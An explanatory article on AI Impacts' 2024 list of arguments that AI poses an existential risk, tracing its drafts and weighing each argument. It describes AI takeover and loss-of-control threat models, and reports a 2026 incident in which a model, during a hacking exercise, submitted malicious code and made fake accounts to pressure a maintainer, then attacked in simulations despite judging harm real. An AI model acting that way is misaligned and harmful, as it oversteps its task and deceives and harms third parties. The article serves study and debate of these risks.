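# The AI Impacts List of Arguments That AI Poses an Existential Risk

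## How the list came about, 2019 to June 2024

AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, a wiki page from August 2024, sets out ten arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity or take control of the future away from humans. Each argument is a short list of numbered premises followed by a few counterarguments, and most have a longer "argument page" elsewhere on the wiki. Katja Grace is the primary author, and the page also credits Nathan Young and Josh Hart.

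Grace and the AI researcher Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014. AI Impacts says it began as an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes through structured argument, which may partly explain the list's format. The project is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. It says it aims to organise the considerations behind current views on human-level AI and find where people disagree, for researchers, funders and policy-makers. Grace is its lead researcher, with a background in philosophy, economics and human ecology. Early in 2023 the staff moved all their research pages to a wiki (AI Impacts, 2023). Grace wrote the blog version of the list, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), with Young, who posts on the forum LessWrong. The blog version does not name Hart.

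"Existential risk" in the list covers both human extinction and a drastic limit on human influence over the long-run future. The second outcome could include a world where everyone is alive and comfortable but AI systems make all the decisions that matter. *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, an AI Impacts overview page on the same wiki, says that losing control of the future "isn't necessarily bad", though at first sight it is a very bad sign. An argument about loss of control therefore has to show both that humans lose control and that something bad follows. The definition also fits awkwardly with one of the ten arguments, in which some humans use AI to impose a future that other humans would hate, because humans still have a large influence over that future, even if a few of them hold most of it.

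### Forerunners

People were sorting the case for AI risk into separate arguments well before 2024. Richard Ngo, a researcher on AI safety, wrote *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) after a conference at which the attendees turned out to have strikingly varied reasons for their concern. Ngo had taken these for facets of a single idea, and now counted at least six arguments, distinct in the sense that a person could believe any one of them and none of the others:

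- Maximisers are dangerous: a superintelligent system will act as if maximising some measure of value, nobody can write down a measure that captures what humans care about, and the system will seize control in pursuit of the wrong one.
- The target loading problem: even with a perfect description of the right goal, nobody knows how to build a system that actually tries to achieve it.
- The prosaic alignment problem: AI systems not very different in kind from today's come to dominate the economy, competition punishes anyone who slows down to align them, and humans gradually lose the ability to correct them.
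- The human safety problem: no human would reliably produce a good future if given absolute power, so an AI that faithfully carries out one person's values is no guarantee either.
- Misuse and vulnerabilities: people use obedient AI to invent weapons, entrench a dictatorship or run huge projects with bugs in them.
- Large impacts: AI will change the world so much that steering the change is worth a good deal of effort.

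Most of these resemble arguments in the list. Ngo's strong form of the last one, that humans would become the second most intelligent species, is close to what the list calls the second species argument. The human safety problem is a looser match, because Ngo worried about power and time distorting anyone's values, whereas the list's version is about people whose values differ. The wiki's argument page on large impacts also cites Ngo's post, according to the change log kept by AI Impacts.

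Ngo also warned anyone compiling such a list that, although more arguments for a claim normally make it more likely, weak arguments are easy to produce. When a field keeps its conclusion while changing its reasons, Ngo wrote, that is weak evidence of motivated thinking. Ngo balanced this with a comparison credited to Beth Barnes. Someone worrying about nuclear weapons before they existed might have feared deliberate use, accidents, a runaway chain reaction or political instability. These reasons are quite different and one was mistaken, but the overall worry was sound.

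*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) laid out a single argument for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI in three parts. First, if people build superhuman AI, any given system is likely to be goal-directed. Second, if it is goal-directed, the outcome it aims for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Third, if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems will be able to take control, either quickly or by gradually accumulating resources. Grace then listed sixteen gaps and objections, and for nearly all of them sketched how the world might look if the gap mattered.

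Grace's objection to the first part was that "goal-directed" covers too much. A pure maximiser has reason to grab anything that gives it leverage, but real systems only approximate one, and they can range from an ordinary thermostat to one that would found a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Buyers may well prefer something closer to the ordinary thermostat. On the second part, Grace disputed the claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that human value is so fragile that leaving out one component, such as boredom, would be disastrous. Grace answered that a face without a nose is a disaster too, but while a child drawing from memory might forget the nose, systems trained on many faces hardly ever do. This reply works if AI learns values about as well as it learns faces, but it doesn't address the possibility, which Grace acknowledged, that a system merely pretends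 to have the values its trainers wanted.

The objection to the third part was that human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and coordination. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the exceptionally clever mathematician John von Neumann working on it. This is a good objection to the idea that one slightly superhuman machine could take over the world, but, as Grace acknowledged, it is much weaker if there are many such machines. A last objection applied to the whole argument. Most of the steps still seem to hold if "AI system" is replaced with "corporation", yet few people expect corporations to destroy humanity, so the argument has to identify what makes AI different.

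Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was "a reasonable concern", but could not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Grace also used the post to try out the arguments on readers, in preparation for AI Impacts pages on arguments for AI risk and their counterarguments.

One of those pages was AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*. It existed in some form by the end of March 2023, when the newsletter mentioned it, and Grace last edited it on 26 September of that year, according to its timestamp. The argument has the same three parts as the 2022 blog post, but defines its terms more precisely. Superhuman AI now means systems that match or beat the best humans at nearly every task and clearly outdo them at some. A system is goal-directed if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. The first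 step now requires only that some superhuman systems be goal-directed, whereas the blog post made this claim about any given superhuman system.

The page also explicitly assumes that nobody takes further special measures against the risk. Grace did not mean this as a prediction. The argument was supposed to help people decide whether to take such measures, so it had to describe what would happen without them. Its conclusion is that the future would then likely be "extinction-level bad by default". The page's assessment of the argument is milder, calling it "suggestive but not watertight". Each premise has substantial probability, so the conclusion has a non-negligible probability.

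### Was there a 2023 version?

The list seems to date from 2024. In early 2023 AI Impacts had the overview page, which the newsletter described as a partly complete cluster of pages summarising arguments for concern. The overview's version of 15 July 2024 contains earlier forms of most of the ten arguments, sorted by scenario, with a verdict on several of them. For instance, it describes the second species argument as "somewhat suggestive" and remarks that it does not appear to be valid. But the overview is a separate page with its own title. The next newsletter, from AI Impacts (2023), covers April to June and reports new compilations of quotations, risk estimates and surveys, but no list of arguments.

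The earliest dated version of the list is a draft that Grace last edited on 18 June 2024, though it may have been in progress for some time before that. Grace and Young presented the finished list on the blog as "a new page" on 13 August. Young made the last edit to the wiki version on 15 August, restoring the text from 13 August. The page's suggested citation gives the year as 2024.

This list is easy to confuse with AI Impacts' *List of possible risks from AI*, which is on the same wiki and dates from 26 September 2023. The 2023 list mostly collects other worries, such as misinformation, biased decisions, unemployment, stronger authoritarian governments and the electricity use of data centres. Many came from replies to a tweet by Grace. It has one line on existential risk and a link to the overview.

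### The June draft and the August list

The June draft of AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* has eleven entries and a notice that it may be "incoherent or inaccurate". The table pairs each entry with the closest one in the August version, based on a comparison of the two texts.

| June draft | August list |
|---|---|
| Risk from competent malign agents | Competent non-aligned agents |
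| Second species argument | Second species argument |
| Loss of control via inferiority | Loss of control via inferiority |
| Loss of control via speed | Loss of control via speed |
| Vulnerable world triggered by AI | Catastrophic tools |
| AI empowers lone actors on catastrophic projects | Catastrophic tools |
| Normal people's utopias are catastrophic to one another | Human non-alignment |
| Powerful technologies raise the chance of catastrophic accidents | Catastrophic tools |
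| AI may produce or accelerate destructive multi-agent dynamics | Multi-agent dynamics |
| Large impacts suggest large risks | Large impacts |
| Powerful systems we don't understand suggest large risks | Powerful black boxes |
| (none) | Expert opinion |

The change from "malign" to "non-aligned" made the name fit the argument. "Malign" suggests ill will, which the argument never depended on. In 2022, Grace's example of a deadly goal was maximising a company's revenue. A non-aligned system is one whose goals are not compatible with human welfare and human values. The longer page on the AI Impacts wiki also uses the new term in its title, *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*.

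Three entries were condensed into "catastrophic tools", and some content was lost. The vulnerable world entry was about technologies that let small groups destroy without letting anyone else defend, and it included AI itself as a possible example. The August summary covers only dangerous non-AI technologies, which AI makes faster to develop and easier to get, and omits the imbalance between attack and defence. The lone actors entry described a different mechanism. Large projects have always needed many people's labour, which hinders any project that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop, and ending humanity is the extreme case. AI that can do the work removes this obstacle. This is arguably the most distinctive idea of the three, but the August summary omits it. Accidents were also dropped, although "powerful black boxes" partly covers them.

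Other entries kept their place in the list but were revised. In June, the inferiority argument covered both decisions that humans hand to AI systems and decisions that AI systems take without being given them, by manipulating the situation. The August version included only the handover, which separates the argument more clearly from the one about non-aligned agents. The June counterargument to the black boxes argument was that it didn't address scale. The August version added the premise that if poorly understood systems are powerful, the harm may be catastrophic. "Large impacts" kept its two premises word for word.

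Expert opinion is the only entirely new entry. The June draft excluded "evidence from opinion", though the overview page already cited a survey of machine learning researchers as general evidence. Expert opinion fits oddly with the other nine entries because it gives a reason to believe in the danger without describing how the danger could come about.

The most consequential change is in the first argument. Its conclusion went from "some chance" in June that the future will go against long-run human welfare to an unqualified claim in August that AIs will primarily control the future and direct it against human welfare or human values. The premises also became more certain, changing from the systems' goals "may tend to be bad" to humans "won't figure out" how to make compatible ones. In effect, the 2023 argument page's assumption of inaction has become a prediction that the attempt will fail.

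This moves the burden of proof. Suppose a reader gives the argument's three premises probabilities of 80%, 50% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance that all three are true is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. That reader should accept the June conclusion but has no good reason to accept the August one. To change the reader's mind about the June conclusion, a sceptic would have to show that some premise is close to impossible. A defender of the August conclusion has to show that all three premises are probably true together, so a sceptic needs only to raise serious doubt about one of them.

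The counterarguments also changed between June and August. June's were more often about size. Under speed, the draft suggested that the burden of proof could be high for something as implausible as the destruction of humanity. Under lone actors, it objected that the argument identified an effect but not its strength. These are the right objections to a hedged conclusion, because "some chance" could mean one in a million or one in two, but both were gone by August. Several counterarguments in the August list begin "It is unclear that" or "It is not clear that", which is a real objection to a flat statement but barely weakens a claim of "some chance".

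The August wording makes it easier for readers to find the premise they reject, but it is a poor guide to what the authors believed. A month before publication, the overview page still called control by malign AI agents "plausible but not guaranteed", and the AI Impacts list opens by saying only that AI "may" cause extinction or a drastic loss of human influence.

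## The August 2024 list: four arguments about losing control to AI

### How an entry is built

Nearly every entry starts with a picture and caption that introduce the idea, usually with an analogy, followed by numbered premises and one to three "selected counterarguments". On the wiki, every entry except expert opinion links to an argument page, and seven of the ten list people who hold the argument. The blog version also lists someone for an eighth, multi-agent dynamics.

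AI Impacts names people who "probably endorse" an argument, while in the blog version Grace and Young write that these people have "favorably discussed" it, which is a weaker claim. Grace and Young also note that people may endorse one argument but think another is stronger. In the footnotes, Young gives each attribution an 80% probability. For some arguments, this is the chance that the person would have endorsed the argument at the time, and for others, the chance that the person would agree that the quotation applies to it. The four arguments about losing control have twelve attributions in total, so at 80% each, two or three are probably wrong.

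The people named under an argument are often better described as having discussed it favorably than as having endorsed it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, is the only person named under the speed argument. In the quotation, he says that if highly capable AI arrives soon after the first warning signs, researchers and decision-makers will have less time to learn from them. That fits the speed argument but falls far short of the conclusion that humans could be left with almost no say.

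### Competent non-aligned agents

The list introduces this argument with computer games, where AI opponents have goals directly opposed to the player's and increasingly win. Its argument page keeps the three steps of the 2023 version and its two assumptions, that humanity builds superhuman AI and that nobody takes further special action. AI Impacts gives reasons for each step:

- Some superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed. Goal-directed systems are worth money, and people will probably think they need them more often than they do. Training may also produce such systems by accident. And a system whose goals are slightly inconsistent may have reason to tidy them up (a "coherence argument"), so weak goal-directedness could become stronger.
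- The outcomes these systems prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction. Nobody can write down the goals of even one human, and most other goals conflict with human ones because they give a system reasons to seek knowledge and power. Developers also don't know how to give a system any particular goal. If they learned how, different developers could still choose different goals, and the safer systems might lose out commercially.
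- If most superhuman systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. One system might destroy humanity quickly, with technology it invented or after a rapid cycle of improving itself, because humans who oppose its goals are a threat to them. Or many systems might gradually gather power and resources, which come more easily to the more intelligent.

The definition of "goal-directed" is deliberately loose enough to cover humans, who make inconsistent choices but still reliably bring some things about. This makes the first step easy to accept but the second harder to reach. A horse has goals too, and AI Impacts points out that it is probably worth more to its owner than a horse that zealously optimised for something would be.

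Much of the argument therefore depends, as AI Impacts acknowledges, on how much badly motivated AI there is, how far its goals are from human ones, how much smarter it is than humans, and how easily it can do damage. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) illustrates the point about goals with a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea, which is misaligned but nothing to fear. The paper also discusses an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys and picked up the additional goal of collecting keys. The training failed to give the agent the intended goal, but collecting keys is nowhere near as bad as extinction. People already live alongside others whose values differ from theirs, and an AI that learns one person's values imperfectly might still have values closer to that person's than many other humans do.

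Philosophers have also recently challenged the idea that agents seek power by default. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that they mostly criticize existing arguments and don't claim to show that the idea is false. Even if the idea is right, the argument for catastrophe also requires that developers can't be confident, before they first deploy a system, that they have trained out its tendency to seek power, and that superhuman systems that seek power can do catastrophic harm.

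One reader commented that the premise about bad goals was more convincing when computers could barely handle language. Today's models learn from human writing and work as assistants, so they have a good grasp of what people want. This is a fair reply to the old worry that an AI would misunderstand its instructions, but a system can know what people want and not act on it. For example, in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access and its usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer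 into accepting it, though UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then ran simulated versions of the exercise. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. This is good evidence that developers can't yet reliably make a model respect other people's interests. It is much weaker evidence of goals that would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction, since the model seems to have been overreaching on a task that humans had set.

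Several objections on the argument page are about competence instead of goals. One is that humans would have AI tools of their own, so superhuman systems may have only a small advantage over them. This is reassuring only if the tools are trustworthy. If they are themselves goal-directed systems with bad goals, humans are worse off for relying on them. Another objection is that some tasks leave little room for improvement. No machine can beat a competent human at noughts and crosses. Most of the value of a fork is in having prongs on a handle, so a machine might design forks more than twice as fast as a human but could never make them twice as good. AI Impacts considers it an open question how much room for improvement there is in the tasks that matter for gaining power. The fork example is slightly misleading, though, because forks don't compete with each other. In a contest over money or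 territory, a small advantage can be enough, even when neither side is close to perfect. A further objection is that intelligence is only one of many things that help in gaining power. This objection seems stronger the fewer resources AI systems start with.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. The three work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and based this fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal risk report. If they are right, the protection that limited capabilities provide will shrink as models improve, as the argument predicts.

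That leaves Grace's question from 2022 of why the argument doesn't apply equally to corporations. One reader thought this needed no explanation, because some corporations obviously could pose an existential risk if nobody kept them in check. When asked whether the same checks would work on AI, the reader replied that governments already struggle to tax multinational companies, which can afford large teams of accountants to find loopholes, and that AI could apply vastly more intelligence to finding them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a different answer, arguing that large institutions have served human interests fairly well because they need humans to work for them. Even a ruthless company needs staff and customers, but an AI system might need neither. This is probably the best available explanation of why the comparison fails, though it wouldn't hold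 if AI remained dependent on human labour.

### The second species argument

One argument is that humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognitive and coordination abilities, so a "species" with abilities superior to those of humans would dominate humans in the same way. AI will in effect be such a species, so on this argument it will dominate humans. The list gives the example of an orangutan that can use a stick to get juice, while humans control the orangutan with tools, buildings and organisations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the same comparison to answer the suggestion that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI. He argues that chimpanzees had reasons to switch off humanity, but humans can anticipate a threat and plan around it.

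The list's version concludes that AI would dominate humans, but domination isn't always bad for the dominated. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* goes further, concluding that humans would lose control of the future and that the future would lose most of its value. Neither version mentions what the AI would want, but some of the people quoted on the argument page do. Richard Ngo writes of AIs that "don't want to obey us", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, writes of two species that want the same thing when only one can have it. Carlsmith likes the comparison as a two-sentence explanation of AI risk but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

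The objection from culture concerns the claim about why humans dominate. A lone human is not much of a threat to a tiger, and human power may come mostly from storing and passing on knowledge. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith similarly doubts that "intelligence" is the best explanation of human control, but notes that AI systems could also form groups and build technology. That reply greatly weakens the objection. The list's wording weakens it further, because its premise includes coordination as well as cognition, while the premise on the argument page includes only cognition.

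One objection to generalizing from the human case is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not dominated them. Intelligence could explain why humans dominate even if the more intelligent species does not always do so. However, elephants and beetles hardly compete, and a defender can say that intelligence matters only above some threshold, which humans have passed and elephants have not. The rule would then rest on a single example. The argument page also objects to the claim that AI will have superior abilities. A calculator is better at sums than any human but does not dominate anyone, so people making this claim have to specify which abilities count.

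The objection from decolonisation is that even if AI is more powerful than humans, it might not drive them extinct or control them forever. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonised countries have eventually become independent. The wiki version is that large differences in capability "don't empirically lead to extinction", whereas Grace and Young write only that they "don't necessarily" do so. Grace and Young's version is easier to defend, since colonisers nearly destroyed some peoples. Survival also isn't enough to answer the argument, because the list counts a drastic loss of influence as an existential risk too. Independence is more relevant because it suggests that domination can end. But colonised peoples had the same natural abilities as their rulers and could acquire their weapons, education and political ideas, while humans may have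 no similar way to catch up with AI.

### Loss of control via inferiority

The list suggests that humans surrounded by advanced AI could be in a similar position to Henry VI, who became king of England as a small child. He had the official power but depended on advisers who were far more competent than he was. As AI systems become much better at making decisions, people will probably hand most decisions over to them. Humans would then lose control of the future, which would probably be bad for them.

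AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* says AI can be superior to people by thinking better, costing less or working faster. A system that reasons no better than a human manager could therefore replace the manager because it costs less. Nobody has to be hostile for this to happen, and each handover can be sensible. A company that insists on human managers, or on having humans check everything the machines do, may lose business to one that doesn't.

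AI companies have already handed some of their own work to AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also covers only one field, at a company with unusually good reasons to delegate.

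The weakest part of the argument is its last step, the claim that the future would be bad even if the machines carry out people's wishes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have much of their influence because others depend on their work. Most people have money to buy coffee because their work is useful to somebody. A state that relies on taxes from its citizens' labour has a reason to listen to them, but it would have much less of one if it relied on taxes from AI profits instead. Voting and consumer choice would still exist, but they would lose much of their force. In the milder version of this future, humans stay wealthy while AI systems command a growing share of the economy and make more of its decisions. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

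Kulveit and colleagues argue that people wouldn't notice and stop this because companies that profit from replacing humans would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this unconvincing. In such scenarios, every feedback loop makes things worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas in the past people have organised against technologies and redirected them. This is a good reason to doubt that most decisions will pass to AI smoothly. It is less of a reason to expect a good outcome, since Jedlička thinks major social conflict could accompany the spread of AI, and that conflict could end well or badly.

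AI Impacts gives two replies. The first is that people already own software that is far better than they are at particular tasks, and it doesn't disempower them, even when it makes many decisions. A route planner, for example, chooses the roads, but the driver still picks the destination. This reply gets weaker as people let software choose the goals too. The second reply is that companies are also more competent than any individual, yet humans avoid being overpowered by them, partly because companies compete for customers. People could likewise keep track of which AI systems are trustworthy and choose among them. This requires people to be able to tell which systems are trustworthy. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't distinguish the honest candidates from those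 who are merely good at interviews.

Cotra's analogy is about dishonest candidates, which is a different problem from delegation. The argument page explicitly includes that problem, because it keeps the June draft's point about AI systems that make decisions nobody delegated to them. An AI that does this has aims of its own, or at least acts as if it does. The page's quotation from Ngo is also about deception. It describes AI assistants that manipulate their users until they effectively control large organisations. Only the quotation from Paul Christiano describes loss of control by delegation alone, in a world where machines do nearly all productive work, including management and investment. So the version of this argument without hostile AI has fewer clear supporters than the three names in the list suggest.

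### Loss of control via speed

According to the speed argument, advances in AI will change technology and society very rapidly, and people need time to make choices that are better than random. Similarly, in Tetris, the player's moves get worse as the blocks fall faster, until the player loses. Events could move so fast that humans have almost no relevant choice left, and a future that humans aren't continually involved in choosing is likely to be bad for them.

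AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* adds the example of a car. At 20 metres per second, a driver who takes one second to react travels 20 metres before braking. At 40 metres per second, the driver travels 40 metres, and better brakes don't shorten that distance. The reaction time corresponds to the time people need to notice problems while they are small, prepare for those they can foresee, and understand a situation before acting.

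"Speed" could mean four different things:

- AI systems act faster than the humans they replace. AI Impacts treats this as a form of the inferiority argument.
- Developers produce new AI systems faster than earlier technologies of similar importance developed.
- AI produces other new technologies, such as weapons, faster than people produced comparable ones in the past.
- Technological change alters society faster than before.

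AI research could advance very quickly while factories, laws and habits change at their usual pace. Humans might then lose control of AI development but not of much else.

The best evidence so far concerns the development of AI itself. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that the main cause was the use of AI in the research. The speed-up may not extend to messier tasks, which are harder to grade, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, one of the list's two counterarguments, that AI may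 not produce very rapid changes, has become hard to maintain for AI research, though it remains a reasonable doubt for the rest of society.

The list's other counterargument is that AI will speed up human participation too. How much this helps depends on how much of a response AI can take over. Suppose a government needs ten weeks to respond to a new danger: eight for analysis and drafting, and two for people to deliberate and agree. If AI does the analysis and drafting ten times faster, the response takes 2.8 weeks, about three and a half times faster than before. If events also move ten times faster, the government falls behind. It could catch up by shortening the deliberation, but then humans would give up some of the control they were trying to keep.

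A more radical reply on the argument page is that deliberate steering may never have played much of a role in the survival of civilisations. If so, losing the ability to steer would matter less, and the premise that an unchosen future is likely to be bad would need a separate defence. This reply is hard to test because we can't observe how the twentieth century would have gone without arms control or public health. AI Impacts also objects that the argument would justify worry about many technologies and doesn't seem to pick out the ones that deserve it. That objection is fair if the argument is about speed in general, but it is weaker for a technology that speeds up its own development.

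Carlsmith's remark is about warning signs, where a lack of time could first cause trouble. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July 2026 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after that date.

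## The August 2024 list: six other arguments, and how the ten relate

The other six arguments mostly don't depend on AI taking control of anything. AI Impacts' site index from September 2024 shows only seven of the nine argument pages in the list's folder, because the pages on human non-alignment and catastrophic tools are in an older folder. Expert opinion has no page. The pages for the other five arguments are marked as incomplete, and the one on multi-agent dynamics has a sentence that breaks off halfway.

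### Human non-alignment

A utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian may agree on policy today. With unlimited power, the utilitarian might fill the world with machines that efficiently produce pleasure, the ecologist might return it to nature, and the Christian might build magnificent churches. Each might see the other two futures as a terrible loss. The argument is that AI may give some people or groups much more power, and that they could then choose outcomes that are catastrophic by most other people's values, even if they broadly agree with those people now.

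AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks moral systems agree about everyday cases, because they all had to fit those cases, but disagree about extreme ones. It also quotes Grace's example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but they would still fight over the energy needed to make it.

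The stronger of the two listed counterarguments is that the argument applies to anything that empowers humans, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous. That seems right for something like cheap electricity, which empowers many people at once. But the argument depends on power being concentrated, because nobody could impose a future on everyone else if AI strengthened everyone equally. The list gives no reason to expect concentration, but the argument page for catastrophic tools does. AI could do work that used to need many people's cooperation, so a would-be dictator could manage with fewer willing helpers.

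The other counterargument is that human values might turn out to be similar after long reflection, but this helps only if the people with power reflect before they act. A reader of Grace and Young's post on LessWrong suggested that many people don't want their preferred policy everywhere and would be content with a small region of the universe. But the same reader expected people who want all the power to end up controlling AI, which weakens the reassurance. The argument shows that a catastrophe is possible, but not how likely it is.

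### Catastrophic tools

Some technologies other than AI would apparently endanger humanity if anyone developed them. One argument on the list is that AI development poses an existential risk because AI will markedly speed up the development of these technologies and give more people access to them. The list's historical example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1933 that nuclear chain reactions might be possible, five years before the discovery of fission. A large surge of intelligent effort might uncover several dangerous technologies in quick succession.

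AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* sets out four versions, three of which were separate entries in the June draft. The other, about faster discovery, is probably the weakest. If AI brings forward a weapon and the defence against it by the same number of years, the danger comes sooner but isn't necessarily greater. AI Impacts similarly objects that AI should also speed up work to reduce such risks. This objection doesn't apply to the version about technologies that help small groups attack without helping anyone defend, but AI Impacts acknowledges that it's unclear how much this raises the risk.

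Wider access matters more than speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every group able to build a world-ending weapon has an independent 0.1% chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one group uses it that year is about 1% with ten such groups and about 63% with a thousand. This weakens the listed counterargument that developing a catastrophic technology doesn't make its deployment highly likely. A few governments might go decades without using such a weapon, but a thousand groups are much less likely to.

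The better counterargument is that technologies able to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. One LessWrong reader thought nobody would stand by this, since AI can already make predictions about proteins and has obvious uses in biological weapons. But a weapon that kills millions is much easier to imagine than one that kills everyone or permanently disempowers the survivors. The conclusion that AI "poses an existential risk" is also easy to defend, because even a tiny risk would make it true.

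### Powerful black boxes

Humans have developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms. AI developers instead start with a random system and repeatedly modify it towards the behaviour they want, so they don't understand how the resulting system works. Systems that nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences, and if the systems are powerful, those consequences may be catastrophic.

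Most AI researchers don't expect this ignorance to end soon. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 912 researchers in 2023 whether users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. Only 20% thought this was more likely than not.

One listed counterargument is that people often use things they don't understand, such as biological products. Medicine is a good example, and the list itself compares AI with a drug in an early clinical trial. Doctors can use a drug safely without knowing how it works because researchers first try it on a few people and watch what happens. This approach works for AI if systems behave in use as they do in tests and the first serious failure is small enough to recover from.

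The more damaging objection is about scale. Grace, Young and Hart (2024) acknowledge in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* that an unusually high risk of undesired consequences doesn't imply a non-negligible risk to humanity as a whole. The list's premise about power only partly answers this objection. A powerful system can do more damage than a weak one, but that doesn't establish how likely the worst damage is.

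### Multi-agent dynamics

Competition can lead to results that none of the competitors want. Sometimes this happens because any behaviour that survives well spreads, whether or not anyone likes it. In other cases, the stakes are so high that each well-meaning party's best strategy is dangerous for everyone involved, as with nuclear weapons in the twentieth century. The list adds that AI will make such competition more intense, but doesn't draw a conclusion about existential risk.

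Most of the examples in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* are modest. Companies can treat their workers well partly because customers don't compare prices carefully. If AI tools compared prices perfectly, a company might have to cut wages to survive, and customers would gain little. Companies might also have to use AI to find pesticides whose harms are harder to trace, because a competitor would otherwise do it first.

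The only counterargument in the list is that AI could make competition either worse or better. For instance, rivals race partly because they are unsure who will win, so AI that gives them better information about their positions might make them race less. On the argument page, AI Impacts adds that it knows of no case where competition led to an existential outcome. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since nobody would be left to record a competition that ended humanity, but the claim that worse competition would lead to extinction still needs an argument.

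There is now good evidence that AI developers are in a competition they dislike. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly see a race they can't safely slow by themselves. These statements should be treated with some caution, because "our rivals would only carry on" is also a convenient excuse. They also describe a race to build AI, whereas the list's premise is about how AI affects competition in general. A race among developers is dangerous mainly because hurried companies are more likely to release something like a non-aligned agent. It therefore seems better to treat the argument as a reason to raise one's estimates of the risk from some of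 the others than as a separate route to catastrophe.

### Large impacts

The argument from large impacts is only that AI development will have very large impacts relative to the scale of human society, and that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. The list illustrates this with Columbus's voyage to America.

Despite its title, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) instead concludes that AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence. It argues that advanced AI will probably have a large impact and is therefore more likely than other developments to affect humanity's long-term course. Other things being equal, developments with larger effects are more worth influencing, and AI currently looks possible to influence.

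Neither conclusion follows from the other. A new vaccine with no serious dangers could be worth influencing, because getting it to people sooner would save lives. An asteroid that nobody could deflect would be an enormous risk, but trying to influence it would be pointless. The 2021 argument therefore works only if AI can be influenced. The list's version doesn't require that, but it does require a connection between impact and danger, which the argument page doesn't supply.

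The strongest listed counterargument is that "large impact" is too vague. Electricity production has a huge impact compared with a world where it stops, but nobody calls electricity companies an existential risk. The argument page extends this objection to what counts as a single development. Anyone can make a development look bigger by lumping more things together. The other listed counterargument is that, by the argument's reasoning, a butterfly's tiny effects should keep everyone at home. This is weaker because a butterfly is as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one.

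A large impact is a reason to expect an extreme outcome, but the outcome could be extremely good. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the long-run effects of human-level AI, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad results.

### Expert opinion

According to the list, the people best placed to judge the risk include AI researchers, forecasters, experts on AI risk and relevant social scientists. The median member of each group often assigns a substantial probability to human extinction or similar disempowerment. The wiki gives 5% as an example, while Grace and Young write "0.4% to 5%" on the blog.

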